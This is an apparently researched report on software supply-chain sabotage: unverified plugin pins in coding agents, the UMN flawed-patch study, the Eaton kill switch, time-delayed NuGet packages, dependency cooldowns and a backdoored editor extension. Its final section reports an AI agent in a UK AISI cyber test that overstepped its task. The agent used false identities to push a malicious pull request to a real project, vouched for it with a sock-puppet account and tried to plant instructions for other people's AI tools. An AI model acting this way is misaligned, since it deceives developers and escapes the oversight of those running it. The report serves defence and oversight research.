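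Linux distributions have gone furthest in adopting reproducible builds. In May, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that its software now blocks unreproducible new packages from entering testing, the branch that becomes the next release, along with updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Packages that were already unreproducible can stay, and Gevers (2026), writing for the release team, said there would be exceptions. In an undated set of test builds for the next release, Reproducible Builds counted 36,485 reproducible packages, or 95.4%. More than 90% of the Nix collection's 80,000-plus packages are reproducible, according to a paper quoted in Reproducible Builds' February report.

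Application packages are much less reproducible. *No Snake Oil*, a paper in Reproducible Builds' July report, studied 12,180 popular releases on PyPI. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced files identical to the published ones in only 15.4% and 19.1% of rebuilds. A program written for the study to ignore harmless differences raised the share of matches to 60.2% and 78.9% among rebuilds that used equivalent source. The program makes checking much more practical, but its users have to trust its rules about which differences are harmless.

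Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, were even less reproducible. In a study of 2,000 GitHub repositories, only 56% produced an image, and only 2.7% of those images were reproducible without changing the build set-up.

Builds also become harder to reproduce over time, which matters when people discover sabotage late. F-Droid, a store of open-source Android apps, rebuilds apps from source before publishing them. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions that F-Droid had already reproduced, some more than seven years old. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those still matched bit for bit, or about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. An investigator who may need to check an old release should therefore keep a copy of its dependencies as well as its source.

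PyPI has no standard way to make reproducible builds. Cannon (2026) explains in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that PyPI packages do not record which source code they came from, and that one of the two package formats has no place to list the build tools. He proposes that companies that already rebuild packages report successful rebuilds to PyPI so everyone can see them.

Overall figures for signed provenance are harder to find, but researchers still have to infer which commit many packages came from. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences examined 2,984 popular PyPI packages and found that matching version labels to commits failed for about 15% of them. Auditing the gaps would have meant reviewing more than 10.3 million commits. The team cut this to under 65,000 by comparing file contents instead. Provenance naming the exact commit would spare auditors that search,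 as long as the software installing the package verified it.

### Coding agents that did not verify their plugins

In September 2026, *Plugin4Shell* reported that four coding agents had left out this last step: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The report came from AIR, a security company that sells its own plugin marketplace. All four agents install plugins, which are add-ons that run with the user's access to files and systems.

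Marketplaces guard against later tampering by pinning each plugin to the commit hash of a reviewed version. This is meant to ensure that agents install only the code the reviewer saw. The four agents requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

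This resembles the SolarWinds attack because reviewers approve one version and users run another. The attack could also be slow, since a plugin might behave well for months before its owner, or someone who had taken over the repository, replaced it with a malicious version. AIR says millions of agents were vulnerable, which measures exposure rather than attacks. AIR has a commercial interest in the problem and says its own marketplace customers were unaffected, but Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products in response.

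The repair takes one line of code, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). After fetching a plugin, the agent compares the version on disk with the pinned one and stops if they differ. To get this fix, Claude Code users need version 2.1.179 or later, and Codex users need version 0.146.0 or later. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to repair Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR points out that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem because the missing check belongs in the agent.

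## The flawed patches sent to the Linux kernel

Checks on a build can confirm that a program matches its source, but someone still has to judge whether the source is safe. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested how well reviewers do this. They sent, under false names, deliberately flawed changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They concluded that a saboteur could get such changes past review, although the developers accepted none of the changes that contained a real flaw.

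The following April, a senior kernel developer mistook a poor but honest change from the same university for more sabotage. He banned the whole university from contributing, and other developers had to re-examine 435 of its earlier commits.

### What became of the five patches

Kernel developers send each other proposed changes, called patches, by email. Reviewers reply on public mailing lists, and the maintainer of the part of the kernel being changed decides whether to accept the patch.

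Wu and Lu used the name "hypocrite commits" for small patches that fix a minor problem but also introduce a flaw. They argued that reviewers can miss the harmful side effects of a small change because the surrounding code is complex. They also studied 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs. The committee of IEEE S&P (2021), a leading security conference, accepted their paper, and its reviewers' scores put it in the top 5% of submissions.

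The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports the kernel's development, has a Technical Advisory Board that represents kernel developers. The board reported on the affair on 5 May 2021. In an email the next day, the developer Pavel Machek quoted its timeline, which lists five patches sent under false identities between 4 and 21 August 2020. The conference committee also traced all five:

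| Patches | What they contained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Real flaws, planted on purpose | Developers did not accept them |
| 1 | An attempted flaw that turned out to be correct code | Developers accepted it |
| 1 | An ordinary fix, sent from a false account by mistake | Not part of the study |

A Linux review board concluded that none of the flawed code reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

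These results do not support the paper's main claim. The IEEE S&P committee checked the patches, called the paper's description of them ambiguous and in places misleading, and found no convincing evidence for its main claims. Three rejections don't prove that review works either, because reviewers who stopped only half of such patches would stop all three about one time in eight.

It is also unclear how many of the flaws the reviewers saw. *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) describes how the researchers waited until a maintainer answered "looks good", then pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct patch. That suggests reviewers had missed the flaws. According to the committee, however, the developers' reasons for not accepting the patches varied and did not necessarily involve the flaws. One reviewer denies that he missed anything. In *Looking back at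 the UMN episode*, a comment on a later article, error27 (2021) wrote that the researchers blamed him for overlooking a memory error that did not exist.

The accepted patch is more worrying than the three rejected ones. Its senders meant it to be harmful, and it was harmless only because they made a mistake. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that none of the four study patches got past review. The committee's account that one was accepted is probably right, since its members specifically investigated which patches had entered the kernel.

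No planted flaw entered the software, so this case can't show how long one would take to cause harm or be detected. The deception still lasted for months. Lu publicised the study in November 2020, but when the researchers apologised on 24 April 2021, they had still not identified the three flawed patches, saying that doing so would reveal who had reviewed them. The developers learned of the test only because the researchers announced it, which a real saboteur would not have done.

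### The ban and the re-examination

On 6 April 2021 Aditya Pakki, another member of the research group, posted a patch to the kernel's file-sharing code. According to *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021), one developer questioned the patch the next day and another rejected it the day after. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, then accused the group of testing reviewers again.

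Pakki replied that his patches came from a new code-analysis tool that wasn't yet very good. Kroah-Hartman did not believe him. He told maintainers to reject patches from the university's email addresses by default and prepared to remove 190 earlier ones. Another 68 needed checking by hand.

Pakki appears to have been telling the truth. The board announced on 22 April that the recent patches seemed to be in good faith, according to an article from the Linux news site LWN quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The ban would not have stopped the original study, because Wu and Lu had sent its patches from Gmail accounts.

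The board and other kernel developers then went through the university's earlier work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

| Finding | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80% |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 | 9% |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 | 6% |
| No longer relevant | 12 | 3% |
| Older than the research group | 9 | 2% |
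| Removed at the author's request | 1 | Under 1% |

The review showed that most of the patches were fine. Kroah-Hartman had called the submissions "almost universally wrong", citing as proof that developers had already removed or repaired some of them. The review also took a lot of work, and the board thanked 85 developers for helping, as noted in a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

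### Telling a planted flaw from an honest mistake

Of the university's commits that had passed review, 64 were flawed. Developers had already fixed 25 of these, and the other 39 needed fixing. The university says its researchers sent all 64 in good faith. If so, only the three patches from the study were deliberately flawed, or about one in 22 of the 67 known flawed patches. The true share is lower, because this count leaves out honest but flawed patches that reviewers rejected. A flaw in a patch was therefore weak evidence of sabotage, even when the patch came from a group known to have planted flaws.

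A contributor's record can also mislead. Leon Romanovsky, another kernel developer, looked at four of Pakki's accepted patches and concluded that three had added security holes. A careless programmer with a bad tool could have produced the same record, even though it looked like sabotage. The evidence about intent came from outside the code, from the false names and the researchers' own admissions.

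Defenders don't need to know the author's motive to repair the software. The people who re-examined the 435 commits could judge whether the code was correct without deciding what its author intended.

The motive does affect how far to search. A single honest mistake would hardly justify re-reading everything a university had contributed, but someone who has planted one flaw may have hidden others more carefully. Kees Cook, who presented the board's report, wrote that developers re-reviewed all the group's work "out of an abundance of caution". They were sensible not to wait for proof that any particular commit was malicious, because such proof might never have come.

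Motive also matters for how to treat the contributor. On 29 April, a week after the board had accepted that the recent patches were sent in good faith, Kroah-Hartman posted an update that still described commits from the university's addresses as submitted in "bad faith". Machek asked whether the developers now owed the university an apology. Cook agreed that the wording should have distinguished deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

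With a coding agent, motive probably matters less in the search for other flawed changes, since the same model may have made the same honest mistake in hundreds of changes. Motive would still matter when deciding whether to keep using the model.

### How often reviewers find security flaws

The re-examination gives a rough idea of what gets through kernel review. About 15% of the university's accepted commits were flawed, but not all of those flaws affected security, and the figures don't include flaws that reviewers caught. To measure a detection rate, researchers have to give reviewers code that contains a known flaw.

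*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 146 participants, most of them experienced professional developers, reviewed code with a common vulnerability, a failure to check input properly. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability. Many then found it, but 60 people, or 41% of all participants, still did not. Reviewers get no such warning in an ordinary review, so the share who miss a flaw like this would be higher.

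In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues ran an online experiment with 150 participants, asking some of them to pay particular attention to security. They estimated that this instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the checklist was tailored to the change under review.

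Reviewers miss some vulnerabilities even when they are looking for them. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson et al., 2013) reports on 30 developers hired to review a small web application. None found every confirmed vulnerability, and the more experienced developers did not necessarily do better.

None of these rates carries over directly to the kernel. A maintainer knows the code far better than a participant in an online experiment, but may have dozens of other patches to review. The flaws in these studies were also ordinary, whereas someone planting a flaw has a reason to make it hard to see. One reviewer's approval is therefore fairly weak evidence that a change is safe.

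### Two-person approval

The obvious remedy is two-person approval, which SLSA's highest source level requires. A project may go further and require two reviewers besides the author. Two-person approval stops a dishonest or compromised person from merging a change alone, and a second reader may catch what the first missed.

How much the second reader adds depends on independence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each reviewer misses 40% of planted flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose that reviewers miss 10% of the easy half and 70% of the hard half. Each reviewer still misses 40% on average, but now the chance that both miss a flaw is:

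(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ 2 = 25%

In this example, neither reviewer influences the other's judgement. Together they miss more than 16% of the flaws only because the same flaws are hard for both of them. They miss 49% of the flaws in the hard half.

Reviewers also influence each other. The second may read less carefully after seeing the first one's approval, or each may assume that the other has checked the difficult part. A project can reduce this by asking the second reviewer to record an opinion before seeing the first reviewer's, or by choosing people who know different parts of the system, though both options take more time.

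The rule also assumes that the two accounts belong to different people who are not working together. Wu and Lu used two false identities, and at least two of the people who pressed for a new XZ maintainer were probably invented. If a project counts approvals from accounts that anyone can create, one person can supply both. Approvers therefore need an identity or long record that the project has some reason to trust, although the XZ saboteur was a maintainer with such a record.

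### Treating every commit as possibly malicious

Interest in shared approval grew after the XZ backdoor. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of 18 practitioners from 17 organisations. One participant proposed that several parties check each commit, so that security does not depend on a single person. Another described a "zero-trust" policy that assumes any commit could be malicious, and others agreed.

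The kernel developer Guenter Roeck had expected a similar change in 2021. Edge reported that Roeck thought the working assumption had shifted from good intentions to malice, and that he told Lu he had become much less inclined to accept minor fixes from strangers.

A zero-trust policy spares reviewers from having to guess who is honest. Participants at the 2025 meeting thought that people can infer intent only from what a commit does, and that bugs and malice are hard to tell apart. One suggested looking at all of a contributor's commits over time, because a single commit reveals little. This would give an investigator more evidence, but Kroah-Hartman and Romanovsky looked at more than one of Pakki's patches and still misjudged him.

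A commenter under Edge's article argued that verifying a fix properly means repeating the analysis its author was supposed to have done, and that the kernel could never have grown if everyone had to do that. Lin and colleagues likewise found practitioners unsure how to deal with malicious commits and whether they justify major changes to existing processes. Participants also reported that organisations want people to evaluate all AI-generated code, which takes a great deal of work. Reviewers can't examine everything with equal suspicion, so projects will have to save the closest reading for changes that could do the most damage, such as those to build scripts, where one participant said "everyone has blind spots", and to logins and permissions.

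### Testing reviewers without their consent

Projects would learn more about their own detection rate by planting flaws in real reviews, but Wu and Lu did so without asking anyone. Linderud and Torres-Arias made an early formal objection in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter to the conference chairs that two other security specialists also signed. They wrote that Wu and Lu had experimented on open-source developers with no sign of prior ethics approval, had put critical software at risk, and could damage trust between academics and volunteers. They also warned that automatic systems might copy a flawed commit into older kernel versions without copying the later fix.

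Wu and Lu replied in December 2020 that they had studied a process and not individuals, collected no personal information, and stopped every flawed patch before it entered the kernel. They admitted wasting maintainers' time, but said they had kept each patch under five lines and fixed three real bugs. The university's ethics board had also decided the work was not research on human subjects. That decision carries little weight because the researchers asked for it only after running the experiment, and the conference committee later found they had given the board too little detail.

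Wu, Lu and Pakki's best argument, which they made in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), was that asking the maintainers for permission would have put them on the lookout for the flawed patches. *Less is More* supports this concern, since people found much more when they were merely asked to focus on security. A test that reviewers expect would make ordinary review look better than it is.

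But this does not justify the study, because researchers can keep the timing of a test secret without hiding the test from everyone. In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu (2021) accepted that they should have asked community leaders to approve the goals and methods beforehand. Commenters on LWN compared the study with the fake phishing emails that companies send their staff. Employees don't know when one will arrive, but somebody senior has authorised the exercise, and staff have usually agreed to monitoring as a condition of their work.

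The conference committee suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, which would put no real users at risk. Participants would know they were in a study, so they might review more carefully than usual. A company testing its own reviewers could get closer to normal conditions by telling them that tests will happen at some point in the year. Someone outside the review team could keep a list of the planted changes and block them from release.

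## Code set to act later: the Eaton kill switch and the delayed NuGet packages

The flaws in the Linux kernel patches would have done harm only if someone had exploited them. A saboteur can also write code that waits for a date or an event and then acts by itself. Davis Lu, a developer at the power-equipment company Eaton, wrote code that locked out his colleagues when the company disabled his account in 2019. On NuGet, the package registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, someone published packages in 2023 and 2024 that would start crashing programs in 2027 and 2028. Researchers found those packages in 2025.

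### Lu's code at Eaton

Lu had worked at Eaton since November 2007. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and system access, and he then began sabotaging the company. On 4 August 2019, its production servers crashed and employees could not reach them. Some of Lu's code ran in endless loops until servers failed, and some deleted colleagues' profile files. The kill switch went off on 9 September, when Eaton put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop, and thousands of users around the world lost access.

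According to the Department, all this code was in place by 4 August. If so, the kill switch did nothing for at least 36 days. It may have been there much longer, since the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* dates the start of the sabotage to 2018.

Eaton's staff found the first of the code while trying to fix the crashes. According to the indictment, summarised in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, they traced the disruption to unauthorised code on one server and then found the code that deleted profiles. Court filings linked the looping code to a computer using Lu's user ID. ITPro reports that Lu shared the server with other developers, while PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* reports that only Lu had access.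 If others had access, finding the code on the server is weaker evidence of who wrote it. But Lu admitted writing the looping code, according to The Akron Legal News.

PC Gamer adds that the kill switch was on the same server. Eaton staff could therefore have found it after the August crash by reading everything else on that machine within the next five weeks. They would not have needed to be experts to spot it, because Lu had named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", which prosecutors read as "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts.

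Searching production systems for references to individual employees' accounts could reveal such code before it causes a crash. The search would also turn up innocent cases, such as a nightly job that someone set up under their own login, but these are worth fixing anyway because they tend to break when the person leaves. Reviewing pull requests might not have helped, because the indictment describes code installed on a server without authorisation. Comparing what runs on each server with the approved release would be a better check.

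Investigators also had good evidence of intent. Lu deleted encrypted data on the day he had to return his laptop, and his search history showed that he had looked up how to gain higher privileges, hide running processes and delete files quickly.

Brett Leatherman of the FBI said the case showed the importance of identifying insider threats early. The earliest published sign was the reorganisation, but many employees lose responsibilities and very few sabotage anything, so almost everyone on a list of people with grievances would be innocent. Cutting Lu's access did not stop him either. It would probably be more useful to check, before suspending anyone, what each developer can still change without a second person's approval.

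A jury convicted Lu on 7 March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code*). In July a judge refused him a new trial, ruling that the evidence he complained about was not material (Salvatore, 2025, *Coder Who Claimed Evidence 'Ambush' Can't Get New Trial*). On 21 August he received four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with restitution still to be decided. Prosecutors put Eaton's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The defence argued that the damage was under $5,000, according to ZME Science.

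### The packages on NuGet

Lu could sabotage Eaton because he worked there, but a package registry lets strangers get code into thousands of companies. Publishing takes seconds, and an AI model has already published a harmful package. Pandya (2025) described the NuGet packages in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, written for Socket, a company that sells tools for checking dependencies. An account called "shanhai666" published twelve packages, nine of them malicious. Those nine had 9,488 downloads in total, but this doesn't show how many programs used them, because automatic builds often download the same package repeatedly.

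Eight of the nine packages helped .NET programs work with common databases. They did what they advertised, including searching, saving records in batches and splitting long results into pages. About 20 lines among thousands were harmful. After a set date, these lines would crash the whole program at random during database operations, and users would probably take the crashes for an ordinary bug. The earliest date was in August 2027 and the rest were in November 2028.

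The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, was more dangerous and had no years-long delay. Its name imitated Sharp7, a legitimate library for communicating with the Siemens controllers that run factory machinery, and it contained a complete working copy of that library. It could crash a program as soon as someone used it. Within an hour and a half of the program starting, most of the affected commands to the controller would also fail silently, so a machine might not receive a new setting or a safety system might not engage. Pandya names no victims but warns that users may already have been seeing such failures and blaming the hardware.

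Socket reported the packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025, when they were between ten months and almost three years old. This was 21 months before the first trigger date, so the eight database packages were detected before they were set to do harm, and users had time to remove them. NuGet has since taken down all nine, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*.

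Socket's AI scanner flagged Sharp7Extend for malicious code and a misleading name. Pandya doesn't say whether this led to the discovery of the other eight packages. Since all nine came from the same account, anyone who confirmed that one was malicious could have found the rest by checking that account.

Pandya also argues that the long delay would have made an investigation nearly impossible, because the developers who installed the packages would have changed jobs by 2027. That seems too pessimistic for a project that keeps its commit history, which would still show who added the package and when. It would be much harder to connect random crashes with a package that had worked for three years.

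### How a waiting period works

Developers can avoid many harmful releases by not installing very new ones. Suppose the invoicing program uses a library that released version 3.3 a month ago and version 3.4 two days ago. With a seven-day waiting period, or "cooldown", the package manager (the tool that downloads dependencies) installs 3.3 instead of 3.4. If somebody reports 3.4 as malicious and the registry removes it within the next five days, the invoicing program never receives it.

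In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff argued for waiting before installing new package releases. People usually spot a poisoned release of a popular package within hours, so those who update on the first day run most of the risk, according to the summary of his argument in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025). In eight of the ten past attacks Woodruff examined, the attacker had less than a week before discovery, so a seven-day wait would have blocked those eight, according to *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026).

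The attacks since then fit the pattern. Schneider, in *Dependency cooldowns*, counts three major compromises in under two weeks in March 2026. One hit Axios, one of the most widely used packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. The attacker took over a maintainer's account and poisoned both of the package's release branches within 39 minutes. Datadog Security Labs reports that the attack was discovered roughly three hours after release, and calculates that a 12-hour wait would have stopped both it and an August 2025 attack on the Nx development tools. npm received a warning about the Nx attack after about four hours, but the attackers had already stolen passwords and keys from thousands of developers. An attack on LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, prompted Willison (2026) to take up the idea again on 24 March in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*.

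Support for waiting periods has spread quickly. Nesbitt lists the tools that now offer them:

| Language | Tools with a waiting period | Since |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | pnpm, Yarn | September 2025 |
| JavaScript | Bun | October 2025 |
| JavaScript | npm | February 2026 |
| Python | uv | December 2025 |
| Python | pip | January 2026 |
| Ruby | Bundler | June 2026 |
| Rust | Cargo, as an experimental feature | August 2026 |

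In most of these, a developer has to turn on the waiting period. The update service Dependabot now waits three days unless a project opts out. NuGet's own tools still have no waiting period, although .NET projects can get one through Dependabot.

An update service's waiting period doesn't apply when a developer or a coding agent runs an install command directly, so the package manager may fetch a version published ten minutes ago. If the package manager has its own setting for the wait, a company that uses agents should set it there, in a file that the agents can't change without approval.

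### The case against waiting

Woodruff called waiting periods free, easy and incredibly effective. In *on dependency cooldowns*, the blogger insanitybit (2025) agreed only that they are easy. They are not free, because a project that waits a week for every release also waits a week to get fixes for known security flaws. Dependabot deals with this by exempting security updates.

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting to install new releases relies on other people being hacked first, and that if everyone waited, nobody would be left to notice the harm. This is partly right, because waiting helps only if somebody finds the malicious code in the meantime. But that person need not be a victim, since security companies scan new releases as registries publish them. The objection is strongest for harm that shows up only when people run the code, because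 a universal wait might then only delay its discovery.

Woodruff's figure of eight out of ten also comes from a small sample, limited to attacks that somebody found. Researchers can notice code that steals passwords as soon as it runs, which is one reason these attacks lasted only hours. The figure therefore doesn't show how well waiting works against code set to act later.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

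An attack in October 2026 was fast-acting. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code, runs a marketplace for editor extensions. On 29 October, the marketplace served a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for just over 11 hours, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. At most 5,000 users were affected.

*Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company Fireworks AI had exposed an access key that Cursor had given it. The attacker used the key to read stored data, found more credentials there, and eventually replaced files on the server that delivered extensions. The attacker did not break into Anthropic, and Microsoft's marketplace and npm still had the genuine versions.

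The malicious code tried to open a backdoor for remote access as soon as the editor loaded it. On most machines the attacker could not have logged in, because the code contained errors and lacked administrator rights. The code still sent details of the machine to the attacker and left files that remained after the extension was removed.

Heaton (2026) reports in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* that Phorion, a firm that protects users' computers, found the backdoor. Users had the official extension from their editor's own marketplace, and many editors update extensions automatically. Heaton concludes that delaying updates would have worked better here than a list of approved extensions, since this extension would have been on the list. That is right as long as the delay starts when the tampered files appear.

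Nesbitt notes that VS Code now delays automatic extension updates by two hours and that administrators can lengthen the delay. Two hours would have left users exposed for the other nine, but a one-day delay would have been enough to protect them.

The cases so far differ enormously in how long a wait would have had to be:

| Case | Time to detection | Would a seven-day wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
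| Axios, 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Nx, 2025 | About 4 hours | Yes |
| Claude Code extension, 2026 | At most about 11 hours | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 34 days | No |
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | 296 days | No |
| NuGet packages, 2025 | 10 months to almost 3 years | No |

Debian normally kept new packages in its unstable branch for two to ten days before moving them to testing, but the XZ backdoor still reached testing. No practical waiting period would have been long enough to keep out the NuGet packages. A company that refused every package less than a year old could still have installed one of them in 2025, and its other updates would have been a year late.

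### Checks that don't depend on the package's age

The NuGet packages contained their harmful code from the day they were published, so anyone who read it could have found it. A package therefore needs its most careful review when a project first adopts it, though reading a whole package takes far longer than reading the changes in an update. Adoption is also when an agent may add a package simply because its name looks right. Requiring a person to approve each new dependency would at least ensure that someone looks at the package before it is added.

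Software can do most of the code reading. Pandya recommends scanning dependencies before merging and again at installation, and looking for code that checks the date, acts at random or shuts down the program. Each of these has innocent uses. Invoicing software often checks dates, for example, but a database library that can shut down the whole program is much more suspicious. Pandya gives no false alarm rate for Socket's scanner, so it is hard to judge how many harmless packages a reviewer would have to read.

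Comparing a package with a trusted original can greatly reduce the amount of code a reviewer has to read. Sharp7Extend contained an unmodified copy of Sharp7, so a program could have filtered out that copy and left only the additions to review. The same comparison would have worked on the Claude Code extension, where the attacker inserted 66 lines before Anthropic's own code, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). Checking the file's hash against Anthropic's release would have exposed the change without anyone having to read the code.

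The NuGet packages had other oddities that a registry could have checked for on the first day. They listed different author names although one account had published them all, and their signature files were malformed. Neither proves malice, but both are easy to detect.

A tester can also set the clock forward. Pandya estimates that a busy application would crash within seconds once the trigger date had passed, so running one of the database packages with the clock set to 2029 would probably have exposed it. The test would raise some false alarms, because certificates and licences expire too. It would not have found Lu's kill switch, which was triggered by an event rather than a date. To find it, Eaton could have first disabled a departing developer's account on a test copy of its systems and checked what stopped working.

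## The malicious pull request in a UK government test

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new AI models for dangerous abilities. Nobody had told the agent to attack the project. It used false identities to press for approval, as the XZ saboteur probably did, but its attempt lasted 34 hours, compared with more than two years for the XZ saboteur's. A bystander on GitHub warned that the code was malicious, and the project's maintainer refused it. AISI learned of the attempt from a network alarm on 28 July, three days after its agents began acting outside the test.

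### The test and the count

AISI measures how well AI models can attack computer networks. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, gives an agent a goal such as retrieving a protected piece of data, and lets the agent work alone over many steps. In July it was comparing a new range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* of 4 August.

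AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, which normally block dangerous requests and would have hidden some of what the models could do. Both choices were common in such tests.

After the alarm, AISI went through all the runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions on the live internet that went beyond the test:

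| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI warns against reading these as 19 separate incidents. Most were steps in one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

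For the same reason, the table can't show how often either model would do this on its own. Nine of 43 runs is 21% and one of 35 is 3%, but some of the nine may have gone wrong partly because an earlier one had. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions and calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate".

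### What the agent did

The agent first tried to solve the challenge inside the simulated network and failed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent then noticed a machine there contacting GitHub and searched for a repository from which the machine might be downloading software. It chose a project whose developers had no connection with AISI. The agent reasoned that if the project accepted harmful code, the machine would install it in an update and give the agent a way in. The machine was actually unrelated to the project.

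The agent researched the maintainers, submitted a pull request containing malicious code and created several false identities. It denied the bystander's warning, then posted from a second account that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer closed the pull request anyway. The Hacker News reports that a merge would have compromised anyone developing the project and anyone who later downloaded its installers.

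The agent also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant instructions that their AI coding tools might follow. According to The Record, this agent deceived people, whereas the agents in incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the previous weeks broke into outside systems by technical means.

### Two separate discoveries

The people on GitHub had only the code and the conversation around it. AISI credits the maintainer with catching the malicious change, while The Hacker News credits the bystander, who read the diff and objected in public, so it is unclear whether the maintainer would have refused the code without the warning. A member of the public, possibly the same bystander, suspected the code and opened it only inside an isolated environment built for suspicious files.

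The reviewers did better than the review experiments in the previous sections would suggest, but they had more clues. The participants in those experiments were looking for one missing check in otherwise honest code. Here a stranger had submitted code that did something harmful, and a second stranger had vouched for it. One success is also weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch such a change.

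AISI itself discovered the incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models.

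The two discoveries were independent. The people on GitHub could not have known that the account belonged to a government test. AISI had the agent's full transcript, but nobody was reading it. AISI later told GitHub what had happened, and they worked together to notify the affected users and remove what the agent had left behind.

The code never entered the software, so this case has no delay to harm or time to detection in the sense used for the earlier cases. The closest equivalent is the period of about three days, from 25 to 28 July, when agents acted outside the test before AISI knew.

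### Why AISI noticed late, and what it changed

AISI's general security monitoring flagged the unusual traffic after the fact. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch an evaluation as it ran. The alarm was also for the traffic, not the attack on the project, so people found the pull request only because they went on to read the agent's activity.

This gap existed because AISI had decided, when models were less capable, that the risk of giving agents open internet access was acceptable. It admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

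Such controls would probably have been the simplest way to prevent the incident. The agents needed the internet mainly to fetch tools. A rule that allowed downloads from approved sites but blocked new accounts and posts would have stopped the pull request before anyone had to review it. A monitor that read transcripts as the agents worked could also have raised an alarm when the agent began researching the maintainers.

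Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, a base rate of about 8%, so false alarms would have been a much smaller problem than in ordinary software development. With the first section's hypothetical 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, almost nine in ten alarms would have been real.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before it resumed them. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made all three, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could restart most of its evaluations:

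- **Internet access.** AISI restricts what agents can reach, and staff have to justify any access instead of granting it by default.
- **Monitoring.** Software watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the test.
- **Test design.** AISI assumes that a capable model may go beyond its task and limits in advance what it could do. It also checks that each task has a solution by the intended route.

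AISI also searched transcripts of its past evaluations for cases it might have missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts, containing almost four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

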